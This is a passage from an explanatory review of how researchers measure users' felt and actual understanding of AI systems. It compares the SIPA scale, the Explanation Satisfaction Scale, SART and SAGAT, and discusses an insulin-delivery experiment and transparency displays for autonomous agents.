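The SIPA scale builds on the pairing of transparency, understandability and predictability with Endsley's three levels. Schrills and his colleagues consulted existing questionnaires and tests of situation awareness, wrote twelve statements and discussed them with engineering psychologists. Several rounds of testing reduced the twelve to six, two for each level:

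| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Perception | It was transparent to me which information was collected by the system. |
| Perception | The information that the system could acquire was observable for me. |
| Comprehension | It was understandable to me how the collected information led to the result. |
| Comprehension | The system's information processing was comprehensible to me. |
| Projection | With the information accessible for me, the results were foreseeable for me. |
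| Projection | The system's information processing was predictable for me. |

The instructions define "information" as all the data the system can work with and "result" as its output. Users rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), with no neutral option. The SIPA score is the mean of the six ratings. Researchers can also average each pair to get separate scores for transparency, understandability and predictability. They may adapt the instructions to the system under study, but not the statements.

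The separate scores can matter more than the overall mean. For example, one user of the insulin calculator might see every input clearly but not know how it calculates the dose, and answer 6, 6, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Another might have a vague sense of the whole thing and answer 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3. Both have a mean of 3.67. The first user needs to learn that the calculator subtracts active insulin, and only the separate scores give a hint of that.

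The early SIPA scale included a few statements worded so that agreement lowered the score. Schrills and his colleagues removed them, partly because of comments from users, and accepted the drawbacks of a questionnaire on which agreement always raises the score. The ESS has had the same drawback since its statement about irrelevant details was removed. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, so they get high scores on both scales. This tendency makes each scale look more consistent and the two scales look more alike.

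### How well the SIPA scale works

Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness*, tested the scale in two online surveys. One had 317 users of the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app. The other had 230 Spotify users, who created a radio station from a song of their choice and then answered questions about the recommendation system. Cronbach's alpha was .93 in the first survey and .91 in the second, which is high for six statements. This means that people answered consistently, but it doesn't show that they were all thinking of the same thing or of what the scale is meant to measure.

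SIPA scores correlated with trust at .53 among users of the tracing app and at .30 among Spotify users. Schrills and colleagues had expected the two to be related, since people should find it easier to trust a system whose goals and workings they can follow. SIPA scores also correlated with perceived usefulness in the tracing survey (.35), but not significantly in the Spotify survey.

The most encouraging figure, which the paper discusses only briefly, is the correlation of .62 between SIPA and "recommendation experience" among the Spotify users. Recommendation experience was measured with items from a questionnaire on how transparent recommender systems seem to their users. The correlation is about twice that between SIPA and trust in the same group, and more than twice that between SIPA and users' confidence (.26). If the scale measured only a general liking for Spotify, the three figures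 should have been closer together.

Neither survey varied the system, so neither shows whether SIPA rises when a system reveals more of its processing. The average score was 4.24 for the tracing app and 3.34 for Spotify. The two groups also differed in language, country and recruitment, so the gap can't be attributed to the systems alone.

The Spotify users also filled in a plain-language version of the scale. Schrills and colleagues had hoped that short sentences and everyday words would make it easier to use, but people took about 40 seconds to complete either version and judged the two about equally good.

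But the scores on the two versions correlated at only .52. Two questionnaires as reliable as these would correlate at about .90 if they measured the same thing. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the plain statements, which all begin with "I", led people to describe themselves instead of the system. As evidence, they note that affinity for technology, a personality measure, correlated at .33 with the plain version but not significantly with the standard one (.14).

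The rewriting also changed the meaning of some statements. "I have access to the same information as the system" is a much stronger claim than saying that the information was observable. Some of the difference may also be due to fatigue or to participants reconsidering their answers, since they answered several other questionnaires between the two versions. Either way, users ranked noticeably differently on two versions that were supposed to mean the same thing, so researchers should be careful about treating felt awareness as a fixed quantity that any sensible set of questions will measure.

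The 2024 paper prints the plain-language statements twice, once under their own heading and once, apparently by mistake, as the standard English scale. The table above gives the standard wording, from Schrills's dissertation. Researchers who copied the questionnaire from the 2024 paper would unknowingly use the plain version and couldn't safely compare their results with those of other studies.

#### One score or three

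Even if the six answers are consistent, they may not fall into three groups. Researchers can test the grouping with a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well it reproduces the correlations between the answers. Schrills reports one such test, on 70 people with type 1 diabetes who took part in his experiment on automated insulin delivery. The three groups fitted well on the usual indices, but with so few people the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for one index of misfit (the RMSEA, where 0 is a perfect fit and about .06 is a common limit) ran from .00 to .17, so the true fit could be excellent or poor.

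Schrills does not compare the three groups with a simpler model in which all six answers reflect one general feeling. Such a model is plausible because the scores for understandability and predictability correlated at .79. The two surveys of 2024 had 547 participants between them, enough for a much better test, but the paper contains no factor analysis and relies on earlier work for the three groups. The best sign that the groups differ comes from the insulin experiment, where extra information raised felt transparency without significantly raising the other two scores.

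Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) provide outside evidence in *Perceived System Predictability*. They gave the SIPA scale to 200 online workers who had studied a simple program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Alpha was .85 and the correlation with trust was .42, both in line with the earlier surveys. One factor common to all six statements accounted for about 59% of the variance in the total score. The remaining variance could partly reflect differences between the three groups of statements, but it doesn't prove that these are the right groups.

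Schuff and colleagues focused mainly on their own scale, which has six statements about how predictable a system seems. They argue that two statements are too few to capture predictability, because a system can seem unpredictable either when the user has seen too little of it or when it behaves at random. Scores on their scale correlated with SIPA at .86, so the two questionnaires ranked these 200 people in almost the same order. They take the correlation to show that the scales are related but distinct, but it is about as high as one could expect given the reliability of both scales in this sample.

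That is awkward for both scales. If a questionnaire about predictability gives nearly the same ranking as one about all three levels, users may not separate the levels as neatly as the theory does. (Schuff and colleagues' scale isn't purely about prediction, however. One statement is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", which belongs under comprehension.)

The participants also had to predict how the program would classify new sentences. In a statistical model that included both questionnaires, scores on the new scale helped to predict who got this right, and SIPA scores did not. Schuff and colleagues had expected this because SIPA is a broader concept. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model can't reliably separate the effects of two predictors that are almost duplicates. The simple correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was also only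 .05, so neither questionnaire was much of a guide to what these participants knew. SIPA can still measure how informed people feel, but a SIPA score can't replace a test of what they know.

### Rating an explanation and rating a system

Schrills's main reasons for not relying on the ESS are that it can't be used to compare a system that explains itself with one that doesn't, and that it evaluates the explanation instead of its effect on the person. For the second reason, Calero Valdez and colleagues preferred measuring awareness to using the ESS.

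The first reason is sound, because every statement on the ESS is about an explanation, so people who have seen none have nothing to rate. This matters because the obvious question about an explanation is whether users are better off with it than without it. The SIPA statements are only about the system, its information and its results. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw which words had influenced each classification and others saw no explanation, and both groups could rate the same six statements. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) used the SIPA scale to compare two displays on a robot's head.

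This limitation is fairly narrow, and it comes from the wording of the ESS rather than from the idea of satisfaction. The scale can still compare one explanation with another, and it can be used with very simple explanations. In the insulin experiment, Schrills gave it to all participants, including a group whose screen showed only four input values and the result. A researcher could easily change its first statement to "I understand how the system works", which anyone can answer, but the altered scale would need new validation.

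A weaker objection in the dissertation is that the ESS is unsuitable for beginners because it is meant for developers and experienced users. Hoffman and colleagues intended their goodness checklist for researchers, but they designed the ESS for research participants who have just worked with a system, and its eight statements require no expertise.

Neither scale, read closely, supports the second reason, that the ESS is about the system and SIPA about the user. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding, which is a state of the user, and in their first statement users rate whether they understand. Schrills defines SIPA as the perception of system properties and "not as self-perception". None of his six statements has the user as its subject. He chose this deliberately, and the trouble with the plain-language version supports his choice. If "user-focused" describes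 the wording, the label fits the ESS better.

Both questionnaires record users' opinions, but about different things. With the ESS, users rate an explanation, and with the SIPA scale, they rate how well they could follow a system's processing. The SIPA ratings are closer to what the argument about oversight needs, but they aren't ratings of how much users know. If an update hides the calculator's active-insulin line, a well-trained patient may fairly give the calculator a low SIPA score, but that score would be a poor measure of the patient's own knowledge.

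#### Do the two scales measure the same thing?

In the insulin experiment, the ESS correlated strongly with felt transparency (.57), understandability (.67) and predictability (.65), as Schrills had predicted. Taken alone, these correlations might suggest that the SIPA scale and the ESS measure the same thing.

But at the same point in the experiment, the three SIPA scores correlated even more strongly with trust, at .65, .84 and .79. If the correlations with satisfaction meant that SIPA was just satisfaction, these would be even stronger evidence that it was just trust. Among Spotify users, however, SIPA and trust correlated at only .30. The 70 people in the experiment rated the same simulated insulin system several times in one sitting and may have settled into a single attitude towards it, so their correlations are probably a poor guide to how distinct the concepts are elsewhere.

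The two scores should also correlate strongly if explanations work as Hoffman and colleagues suppose, because a satisfying explanation should leave people feeling that they can follow the system, which would raise both scores. To find out whether the scales differ, researchers would have to look for cases where one score is high and the other is low. An experienced patient who reads a clumsy help text might give it a low ESS rating and still find the calculator easy to follow. A new patient might be very pleased with a well-written account of how the calculator works in general, but complain that the screen never shows which injections it has counted tonight. An experiment could produce both situations by varying the help text and the display separately.

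The ESS mostly covers comprehension. It has no statement about whether users could see what information the system had taken in, or about what the system will do next. Hoffman and colleagues list "What will it do next?" among the questions that lead people to seek an explanation, but they connect it with trust, which they measure separately.

The SIPA scale covers all three levels but has no statement about accuracy, so a user could agree completely with all six statements and not know how often the system is wrong. This is a serious gap for an overseer. The ESS does better here because its last two statements cover whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is and when not to trust it. A study of oversight that replaced the ESS with the SIPA scale would lose both statements, but it could add them back as separate questions about the system, since neither depends on an explanation.

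### SART and the System Causability Scale

Researchers had a questionnaire for perceived situation awareness long before explainable AI. R. M. Taylor published the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) in 1990. People rate how much a situation demands of their attention, how much attention they have to give it and how well they understand it. The score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

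Because of this formula, people can appear to gain awareness when a task only gets easier. Someone with 15 points for understanding, 12 for demand and 15 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 15) = 18. If demand falls to 6, the score rises to 24 with understanding unchanged. Schrills objects that SART mixes awareness with workload and so departs from Endsley's concept. This is a particular problem when an AI system takes over part of a task, because automation usually reduces demand. SART could then show an increase in awareness just as the person drops out of the loop.

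The System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, comes from medical AI. It has ten statements about a system's explanations, including whether they were understandable, whether they arrived in time and whether users could adjust the level of detail. The statements also cover whether the explanations fit what users already know, which is useful for doctors because they can compare an explanation with their training. Schrills accepts the scale as a quick overview of an explanation's effects but doubts that it can answer more specific questions, such as whether users can trace how a system reached a particular decision.

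| Questionnaire | What users rate | Levels covered | Usable without explanations | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | An explanation | Mainly comprehension | No | Approval by 35 specialists; a test with eight volunteers |
| SIPA scale | How well they could follow a system's processing | All three | Yes | Consistent answers in three samples; expected correlations with trust and felt transparency; three groups tested on 70 people |
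| SART | Their understanding and attention in a situation | Not organized by level | Yes | In use since 1990, but workload affects the score |
| System Causability Scale | A system's explanations | Mainly comprehension | No | Uncertain for questions about particular decisions |

Of the four, the SIPA scale is the best suited to studying how informed users of an AI system feel. Using it to find out whether they overestimate their awareness takes some care, because there is no correct score to compare theirs with. An average of 4.2 out of 6 doesn't mean users think they understand 70% of a system, so subtracting a test result from it doesn't measure overconfidence.

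Researchers can compare two designs instead. Suppose users of one display average 4.9 on the SIPA scale and users of another average 3.4, but both groups correctly predict 60% of the system's results. The first display would then make people feel better informed than the second does, without improving their predictions. This wouldn't prove that its users are overconfident, since users of the second may be underconfident.

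*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an argument that researchers should measure a human-AI team's performance directly instead of using users' ratings or tests of their mental models, because neither predicts well how much an explanation helps. This makes sense for choosing between two finished designs. It is riskier for oversight, because a team can perform well as long as the AI system does, regardless of how much the person understands.

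## Tests of what users know, compared with what they report

A self-rating measures how well informed a user feels. To find out what the user knows, researchers have to ask questions with right and wrong answers. The main methods differ in when researchers ask these questions and what users can see while they answer.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. Its questions have to fit the job, so researchers first interview experts about the job's goals, the decisions it involves and the information each decision requires. This procedure, called goal-directed task analysis, produces a list of what the operator should perceive, comprehend and project, which the researchers turn into questions. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong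 and Mantua (2023) consider the procedure crucial for trials of military equipment but warn that it takes a lot of time.

The test usually takes place in a simulator. With the settings that Moens and colleagues recommend, it runs like this:

1. Participants do three to five training runs.
2. The real run starts. After at least three minutes, the simulation freezes at a random moment.
3. The displays go blank, so participants can't look anything up.
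4. Participants answer about 10 to 15 questions on all three levels of awareness, in two minutes at most.
5. The simulation resumes and freezes again three to six minutes later. Each scenario has at least two or three freezes.
6. Researchers mark the answers against the true state of the simulation at each freeze, and keep the scores for the three levels separate.

The insulin calculator does one sum and stops, so there is nothing to freeze. An automated insulin delivery system is a better subject because it reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and controls an insulin pump itself. Suppose a simulated system follows the calculator's rules: one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, one unit to lower glucose by 40 mg/dL, and a target of 120. At the moment of the freeze, glucose is 160, 2 units of insulin are active and the user hasn't eaten. The test might include these questions:

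| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much active insulin has the system recorded? | 2 units |
| Perception | What glucose level did it last read? | 160 mg/dL |
| Comprehension | Glucose is above target. Why is the pump delivering nothing? | The active insulin will lower glucose by 80, and a drop of 40 would be enough |
| Projection | Where will glucose settle if the user eats nothing? | About 80 mg/dL |
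| Projection | If the user entered a 30 g snack now, how much insulin would the system deliver? | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 units |

Someone who answers "4 units" to the last question has left out the active insulin. A wrong answer can therefore show which belief needs correcting, which a low self-rating can't do. Separate scores similarly show which part of situation awareness has changed. If a new display raised perception scores from 65% to 90% and lowered projection scores from 65% to 40%, the average would stay at 65%.

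Researchers disagree about how much the freezes disturb people. According to one of the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined, 11 studies looked for harm to performance or workload and none found any. Other reviews call the technique intrusive, and some participants complain about the interruptions. Critics also suspect that the questions work as hints, because someone who has been asked to recall the active insulin may watch that number from then on.

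Hints in the test questions are a particular problem in research on oversight. If the system has lost an injection from its record, asking "How much active insulin has the system recorded?" may be enough to lead the user to the fault. To learn whether users would have noticed it unaided, researchers need separate runs without questions.

Another drawback of blanking the screen is that a patient who knows where to find the active-insulin figure, and would check it before acting, gets no credit if they can't recall it. Moens and colleagues report no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that the technique measures more than memory. But many AI tools leave their inputs on the screen for as long as the user likes, so for these tools the comprehension and projection questions are more informative than the perception ones.

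### Asking while the task continues

When researchers can't stop a task, they can ask one question at a time while it continues. The most popular technique of this kind is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). A signal alerts the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it at a quiet moment, with the displays still on. Researchers measure how long the operator takes to answer correctly, since someone who has the fact in mind, or knows where to find it, will answer faster than someone who has to search.

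The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) is closer to how people use software, but its results are harder to interpret. A slow answer may come from poor awareness or from a busy operator. Operators can put off a question until they have less to do, so the test may miss the moments when awareness is worst. The questions also interrupt the operator, and in 6 of 15 studies SPAM had a negative effect on performance or workload. Researchers can hide the test by having a colleague in the scenario ask the question, as a nurse might ask a patient, "Why has your pump stopped?"

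Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM. One criterion was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a test detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for example between experts and novices. Moens and colleagues report sensitivity of 85.5% across 152 studies for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, its sensitivity was 94%. That leaves about 80% for the other 88, which took shortcuts such as asking questions only at the end.

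These figures are encouraging, but they come from the inventor of SAGAT, and they show how often a test found a difference, not how accurately it measures awareness. The earlier objection about selecting significant results, which Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues set out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), also applies to Endsley's evidence that the tests predict performance. Other work still seems to show a moderate link between awareness and performance, including *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies. It is less clear which test predicts performance better. Moens and colleagues favour SAGAT, while Green and colleagues read the meta-analyses as showing little difference.

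SAGAT is weaker on reliability. In one study of nursing students, its Cronbach's alpha ranged from .37 to .72, far below the values for the SIPA scale. Low consistency isn't always a fault in a knowledge test, since a person may know one fact about a situation and not another. But it means ten questions can give only a rough score for one person, so researchers should rely on differences between groups.

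Eye tracking measures situation awareness without asking questions. It can show that a patient looked at the active-insulin line but not that the patient understood it, so it mostly captures perception. Even for perception, its match with question-based tests is inconsistent. Of ten eye-tracking studies that also used SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation between test scores and at least one measure of eye movement.

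### Predicting what the system will do

In a prediction task, users see a system's inputs and predict its output, and researchers compare the prediction with the actual output. The task suits tools that give one answer at a time, such as the insulin calculator, and needs no simulator. It tests projection directly, along with the mental model behind it.

A test of users' predictions can show who understands a system only if it includes cases where that understanding changes the prediction. If no insulin is active, a patient who knows about the deduction for active insulin and one who doesn't will both predict 7.5 units for the 60 g meal. Their answers differ only when some insulin is active, in which case the first patient predicts 5.5 units and the second 7.5. Both would get full marks on a test that included only cases with no active insulin. Similarly, if a system approves 90% of loan applications,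 a user who always predicts "approve" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything else about it.

People may also predict a system's output well because they know the task. A doctor who works out the right dose will predict a good dose calculator's output without knowing how it works. The doctor's prediction will fail when the calculator is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs to know what it does. So a prediction task for overseers should include cases that the system gets wrong, and researchers should score those cases separately.

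In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used two online experiments and a think-aloud study to compare common ways of evaluating AI explanations with how well people and AI made decisions together. Results from tasks in which people predicted the AI's decision didn't carry over to tasks in which they made decisions with its help. Ratings of trust and preference didn't predict performance on the decision tasks either. A prediction task can replace a rating as a measure of what users know, but researchers still need to test whether users make better decisions.

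### How far ratings match test scores

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared self-ratings with scores on the SAGAT and SPAM tests. Most of the studies found no significant correlation between test scores and SART, the older questionnaire on which people rate their understanding and attention, but a few found moderate correlations. Moens and colleagues describe the results for other questionnaires as inconsistent, with one clearly positive finding from a train-driving simulator.

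Endsley's explanation is that people's ratings reflect their confidence and workload more than their awareness. The outcome may also influence the ratings. After a successful flight, a pilot is likely to report good awareness even if the success was luck. One study directly supports the role of confidence. It used a test called QUASA, in which people answer factual questions and state how sure they are. SART scores were higher when people were more confident in their answers, but lower when those answers were more accurate.

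Many non-significant correlations from small studies don't prove that there is no relationship. SART's formula also mixes understanding with the demands of the task, so its failure to match SAGAT doesn't show that every questionnaire would fail. It is even weaker evidence against a questionnaire about how a particular system processes information.

Studies of AI systems and apps have had similar results, though. For *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) asked 293 people, most of them students, to imagine using a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. Some saw only a forecast or a recommendation to get up earlier. Others also saw a short text or a graph explaining how the app had arrived at it. For the weather app, the text gave the number of degrees by which the forecast might be off, and the graph showed the same range as a band around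 the predicted line.

Participants then rated the statement "I have understood the functioning of the app" and chose the most accurate of four descriptions of how the app worked. On average, they rated their understanding at 6.05 out of 7, and they chose the right description about 72% of the time. But the two measures correlated at only .13. Satisfaction with the explanation correlated with felt understanding (.48) but not significantly with test performance (.08).

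The text raised test scores by 24 percentage points compared with no explanation, but it did not significantly raise felt understanding. So either the people who had learned most hardly noticed, or the others felt just as sure without good reason. The graph did not significantly improve either measure over no explanation. Participants were clearly more satisfied with the text, contrary to what Hein and colleagues had expected.

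The low correlation probably exaggerates the gap. Each person answered only one test question per app, so a lucky guess could move someone from half marks to full marks, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. Both would weaken any correlation. The test may also have favoured the text, because the answer options were in words too. Nobody used a working app, so the results are little evidence of what people would learn from seeing weeks of forecasts turn out right or wrong.

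Still, the figure is close to the correlation of .05 that Schuff and colleagues found between how well people felt they could predict a program that sorts restaurant reviews and how well they actually could. The two experiments used different questionnaires, systems and tests, so a flaw in any one of these is unlikely to explain both results.

Some of these tests are harder to write for a language model. The system's logs show which of the attached files it opened, but there may be no way to check why it left out the second contract. Researchers can still test whether users know how often a model is right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues did so in 2025 with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers when they read the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their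 estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how confident the model was.

### The insulin delivery experiment

In 2023, Schrills and Franke published the most detailed comparison of SIPA ratings with a test. They wanted to know whether people with type 1 diabetes would feel better informed about an automated insulin delivery system, and predict its behavior better, if it showed them more of the information it used.

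Eighty people completed the online experiment, and the analysis covers 70 of them. Schrills and Franke excluded two who had taken more than five hours and one who knew too little about diabetes. After looking at the data, they removed another seven who had given the same rating to every statement or had never predicted a negative value. The remaining participants had lived with diabetes for 14 years on average, but only nine knew anything about automated delivery systems.

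The system was a simulation. Schrills and Franke invented 480 cases, each with twelve pieces of information and an insulin requirement, and two diabetes specialists judged them plausible. The researchers used 400 of the cases to train and test a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the results of many decision trees. The model then calculated the insulin requirement for the other 80, which were the scenarios in the experiment. A negative result meant the person needed carbohydrate instead of insulin.

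Participants saw one of three displays throughout:

- **Low disclosure** showed four values: current glucose, active insulin, carbohydrate still being digested and physical activity.
- **Medium disclosure** added four settings, including the glucose target and how strongly the system corrects a high reading.
- **High disclosure** added four more values that the system had estimated, including how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose and the risk of low glucose in the next hour.

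In each of four rounds, participants looked at 15 scenarios together with the system's results. After every round, they filled in the SIPA scale and rated their trust and workload. They then took a test with 20 new scenarios, shown without the results, and had to estimate to one decimal place what the system had calculated. The score was the average distance between their estimates and the system's results, and the three participants with the best scores could win €80 each. After the test, they filled in the questionnaires again.

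More information made the system feel more transparent, but only from the third round on. The average ratings show why:

| Felt transparency (1 to 6) | After round 1 | After round 4 | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low disclosure | 5.08 | 4.23 | 4.08 |
| Medium disclosure | 4.59 | 4.66 | 4.02 |
| High disclosure | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.02 |

The high-disclosure group felt well informed throughout. The low-disclosure group felt just as well informed at first but gradually became less sure. Schrills and Franke suggest that these participants needed several rounds to realize that some information was missing. Some of them later asked for exactly the values that the other groups could see. A study with only one round would have found no effect of disclosure.

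The groups' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system felt didn't differ significantly at any point, and neither did their test scores. People who could see all twelve values spent more than twice as long on the test as those who saw four, but didn't predict the system significantly better. They had taken about as long as everyone else when they were only watching, so they may have skimmed. Contrary to expectation, the people with the least information reported the heaviest workload.

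Participants' ratings before the test also did little to predict their scores. The correlations were −.11 for felt transparency, −.17 for understandability and −.08 for predictability, none of them significant. With 70 people, a correlation has to exceed about .2 to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship, though a strong one is unlikely.

Schrills and Franke conclude that high disclosure may lead to a mismatch between SIPA and the ability to predict a system's results. The high-disclosure group gave higher ratings for transparency, but these were justified, because the transparency statements ask whether users could see what information the system had, and they could. The test measured predictability, and the groups did not differ significantly in their predictability ratings or their test scores. The mismatch between groups appears only if someone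 takes felt transparency as a sign that users can predict the system. Designers might well do that, since a display that people call transparent looks like a success.

Confidence was more clearly misplaced in the first round, where people who saw a third of the relevant information rated the system's transparency 5.08 out of 6. They had no way of knowing what the display left out, which is a general weakness of asking users whether they can see everything a system uses.

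Taking the test lowered people's ratings on all three levels, but least in the high-disclosure group. Felt predictability dropped from 3.64 to 2.89 in the medium-disclosure group and from 3.35 to 3.06 in the low-disclosure group, but only from 3.83 to 3.77 in the high-disclosure group. The other two levels show the same pattern. The high-disclosure group stayed almost as confident as before, even though it did no better on the test than the other groups. This is the experiment's best evidence that disclosure can preserve an inflated sense of understanding, but it is tentative because Schrills and Franke didn't test whether the drops differed between groups by more than chance.

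The system may have been too hard for participants to predict. On cases held back from training, the random forest's results differed from the specified insulin requirement by 3 units on average, so a participant who worked out every requirement perfectly would still have been about 3 units away from the system's results. Sixty examples are also few for learning the quirks of a model with twelve inputs. If hardly anyone could do the task, it was unlikely to separate those who understood the system from those who didn't. Schrills and Franke also had not preregistered their hypotheses about the prediction test.

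Schrills and Franke also acknowledge that patients never have to guess a dose to one decimal place, but do need to know what difference it will make if they tell the system about a bicycle ride. They propose showing a scenario, changing one or more values and asking how the result would change. Researchers could then score the direction of the answer as well as its size, and give patients credit for knowing that exercise lowers the dose.

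Some participants in the high-disclosure group wanted to know how much of the dose was for food and how much was to correct their glucose. The calculator's formula breaks the dose down this way, but the group was shown only the twelve inputs and the result. They may have needed the breakdown to predict anything.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding after a test is the usual sign of the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people who believe they understand a zip or a flush toilet often lower their rating once they have to explain how it works. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same effect in explainable AI among 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 online workers, none with a technical background. Participants used a spreadsheet-like display of the Shapley values (each input's contribution) for individual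 results to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less once the researchers tested their understanding.

Displays of this kind create the illusion because each explanation is correct and easy to follow, and after a dozen of them people feel that they know the model. But a list of contributions to one loan decision doesn't show what would happen to an applicant with a different income. A user of the insulin calculator who has seen "active insulin: −2 units" many times may still not know whether the deduction can reduce the meal dose or only the correction dose.

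Schrills and Franke recommend using this effect. An insulin delivery system could prompt new users to predict its results during the first weeks, so that they compare their expectations with what it does. This seems sensible and takes little effort. But lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. A hard test can discourage people whether or not they understand the system well, and Schrills and Franke report how test scores relate to ratings given before the test, not after it. To establish that prediction tasks improve calibration, researchers would have to show that confidence falls mainly among people who predict badly.

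### When a questionnaire is the right tool

Green and colleagues think tests and ratings capture different information, so they don't rank tests above ratings in general. They accept an established questionnaire when a system might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it. If a system is meant to improve awareness, they want objective tests and a comparison with the system it replaces.

A questionnaire is also the right choice when the research question is about feelings, such as why patients give up an insulin system, or about complaints. If users of a new display say they can't tell what information it uses, the designer has something to fix even if the users' test scores are fine.

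Researchers can't freeze a real insulin pump to test its user, and a hospital won't let them blank a radiologist's screen during a night shift. Questionnaires work in these settings, cost little, and allow comparisons between very different systems because the statements can stay the same. Test questions have to be adapted to each system, and Moens and colleagues ask researchers to publish theirs so that others can check and reuse them.

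For oversight, the most useful design collects both test results and self-reports from the same people. The simplest way is to ask users how sure they are of each answer on a factual test. QUASA does this, which puts confidence and knowledge on a common scale, as the SIPA scale does not. A user who is 85% sure on average and gets six out of ten answers right is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Researchers who also want a SIPA score should collect it before the test, since taking the test is likely to change it.

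## Experiments that vary what the system shows its user

To find out how a display affects users, researchers keep the system the same, change what it shows, and compare users' awareness, workload or performance. A knowledge test alone can show that one user understands a system better than another, but not whether the display caused the difference. The insulin delivery experiment varied how many of the system's inputs users saw. Other researchers have added reasons, plans and forecasts to the display, often using a scheme that assigns each kind of information to one of the three levels of awareness.

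### What a display would contain at each level

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed such a scheme for agents, meaning programs or robots that pursue goals with some independence. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds the results the agent predicts, how likely they are and how uncertain the prediction is.

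Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, match explanations to the same levels. Level 1 explanations describe what the system did, level 2 explanations describe why, and level 3 explanations describe what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. The framework covers AI systems in general, including those that only classify things.

Take the simulated insulin delivery system from the previous section, frozen at the same moment. Under the two schemes, its screen might contain the following (the range around the forecast is invented):

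| Level | Agent transparency model | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target 120. Glucose 160. 2 units active. Delivering nothing. | Inputs: glucose 160, 2 units active, no meal. Output: 0 units. |
| 2 | Active insulin will lower glucose by 80, and a drop of 40 would be enough. | The same reason, perhaps with the rule: one unit lowers glucose by 40. |
| 3 | Glucose should settle at about 80, probably between 65 and 95. | With a 30 g snack, the system would deliver 2 units. Without food, it would deliver insulin only if glucose were above 200. |

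The forecast on the left warns the user to eat something. The examples on the right show the user how the system responds to food and high readings, and the user can apply that knowledge on later days too.

Chen and colleagues don't require users to work through the levels in order. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. A patient whose alarm goes off at 3 a.m. probably wants the forecast and can do without the calculation behind it. But the calculation is useful if the system's records are wrong, because a patient who reads "2 units active" can compare it with what they remember injecting.

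The schemes disagree about the level at which some information belongs. The transparency model puts an agent's plan at level 1, because the plan is part of what the agent intends. SAFE-AI puts a plan that the agent is already carrying out at level 3, because it lets the user predict the next action. The transparency model puts uncertainty at level 3, whereas the National Academies committee treats it as part of awareness at several levels, starting with missing or unreliable data. For example, a loose contact in a glucose sensor makes the reading of 160 doubtful before anyone makes a forecast. "A level 3 display" can therefore mean different things, so it is safer to compare experiments by what people saw.

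The word "transparency" presents a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues use it for a quality of the interface, while Australia's DST Group, a defence research organization, uses it for the operator's awareness of what an agent is doing and intends to do. Under DST Group's definition, a more transparent system is one whose operator is more aware, so no experiment could test whether transparency improves awareness. Here, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, transparency means what the display contains.

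Chen and colleagues expected the extra information in such displays to raise workload, since people would have more to read. They also expected it to help people calibrate their trust better, so that they accept the system's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. If a system is unreliable, a display that reveals this should make people trust it less.

### Displays that improved awareness

The transparency model has guided several experiments for the U.S. military, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews. In one of them, Selkowitz and colleagues simulated a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while they kept track of the robot on a separate display. Each of them did the mission four times, once with each of these displays:

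- **State:** the robot's location, goal and supplies, and what it had perceived of its surroundings and the squad.
- **State and motive:** also the main motive behind its current plan, such as saving time.
- **State, motive and forecast:** also the resources it expected to use and when it expected to arrive.
- **All of these with uncertainty:** also marks that showed how unsure the robot was of the information.

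The researchers tested awareness with SAGAT-style questions. Perception scores did not differ between the displays. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its actions better when the display added the forecast to the state and motive. Adding marks for uncertainty did not improve these results further. None of the displays changed the workload participants reported, contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected.

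The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Oddly, comprehension improved when the display added a forecast, which in the model supports projection rather than comprehension, so the levels of a display don't correspond exactly to the levels of awareness. Perhaps people infer an agent's reasons from its forecast. A patient who sees that glucose is heading for 80 may realize from this alone why the pump has stopped.

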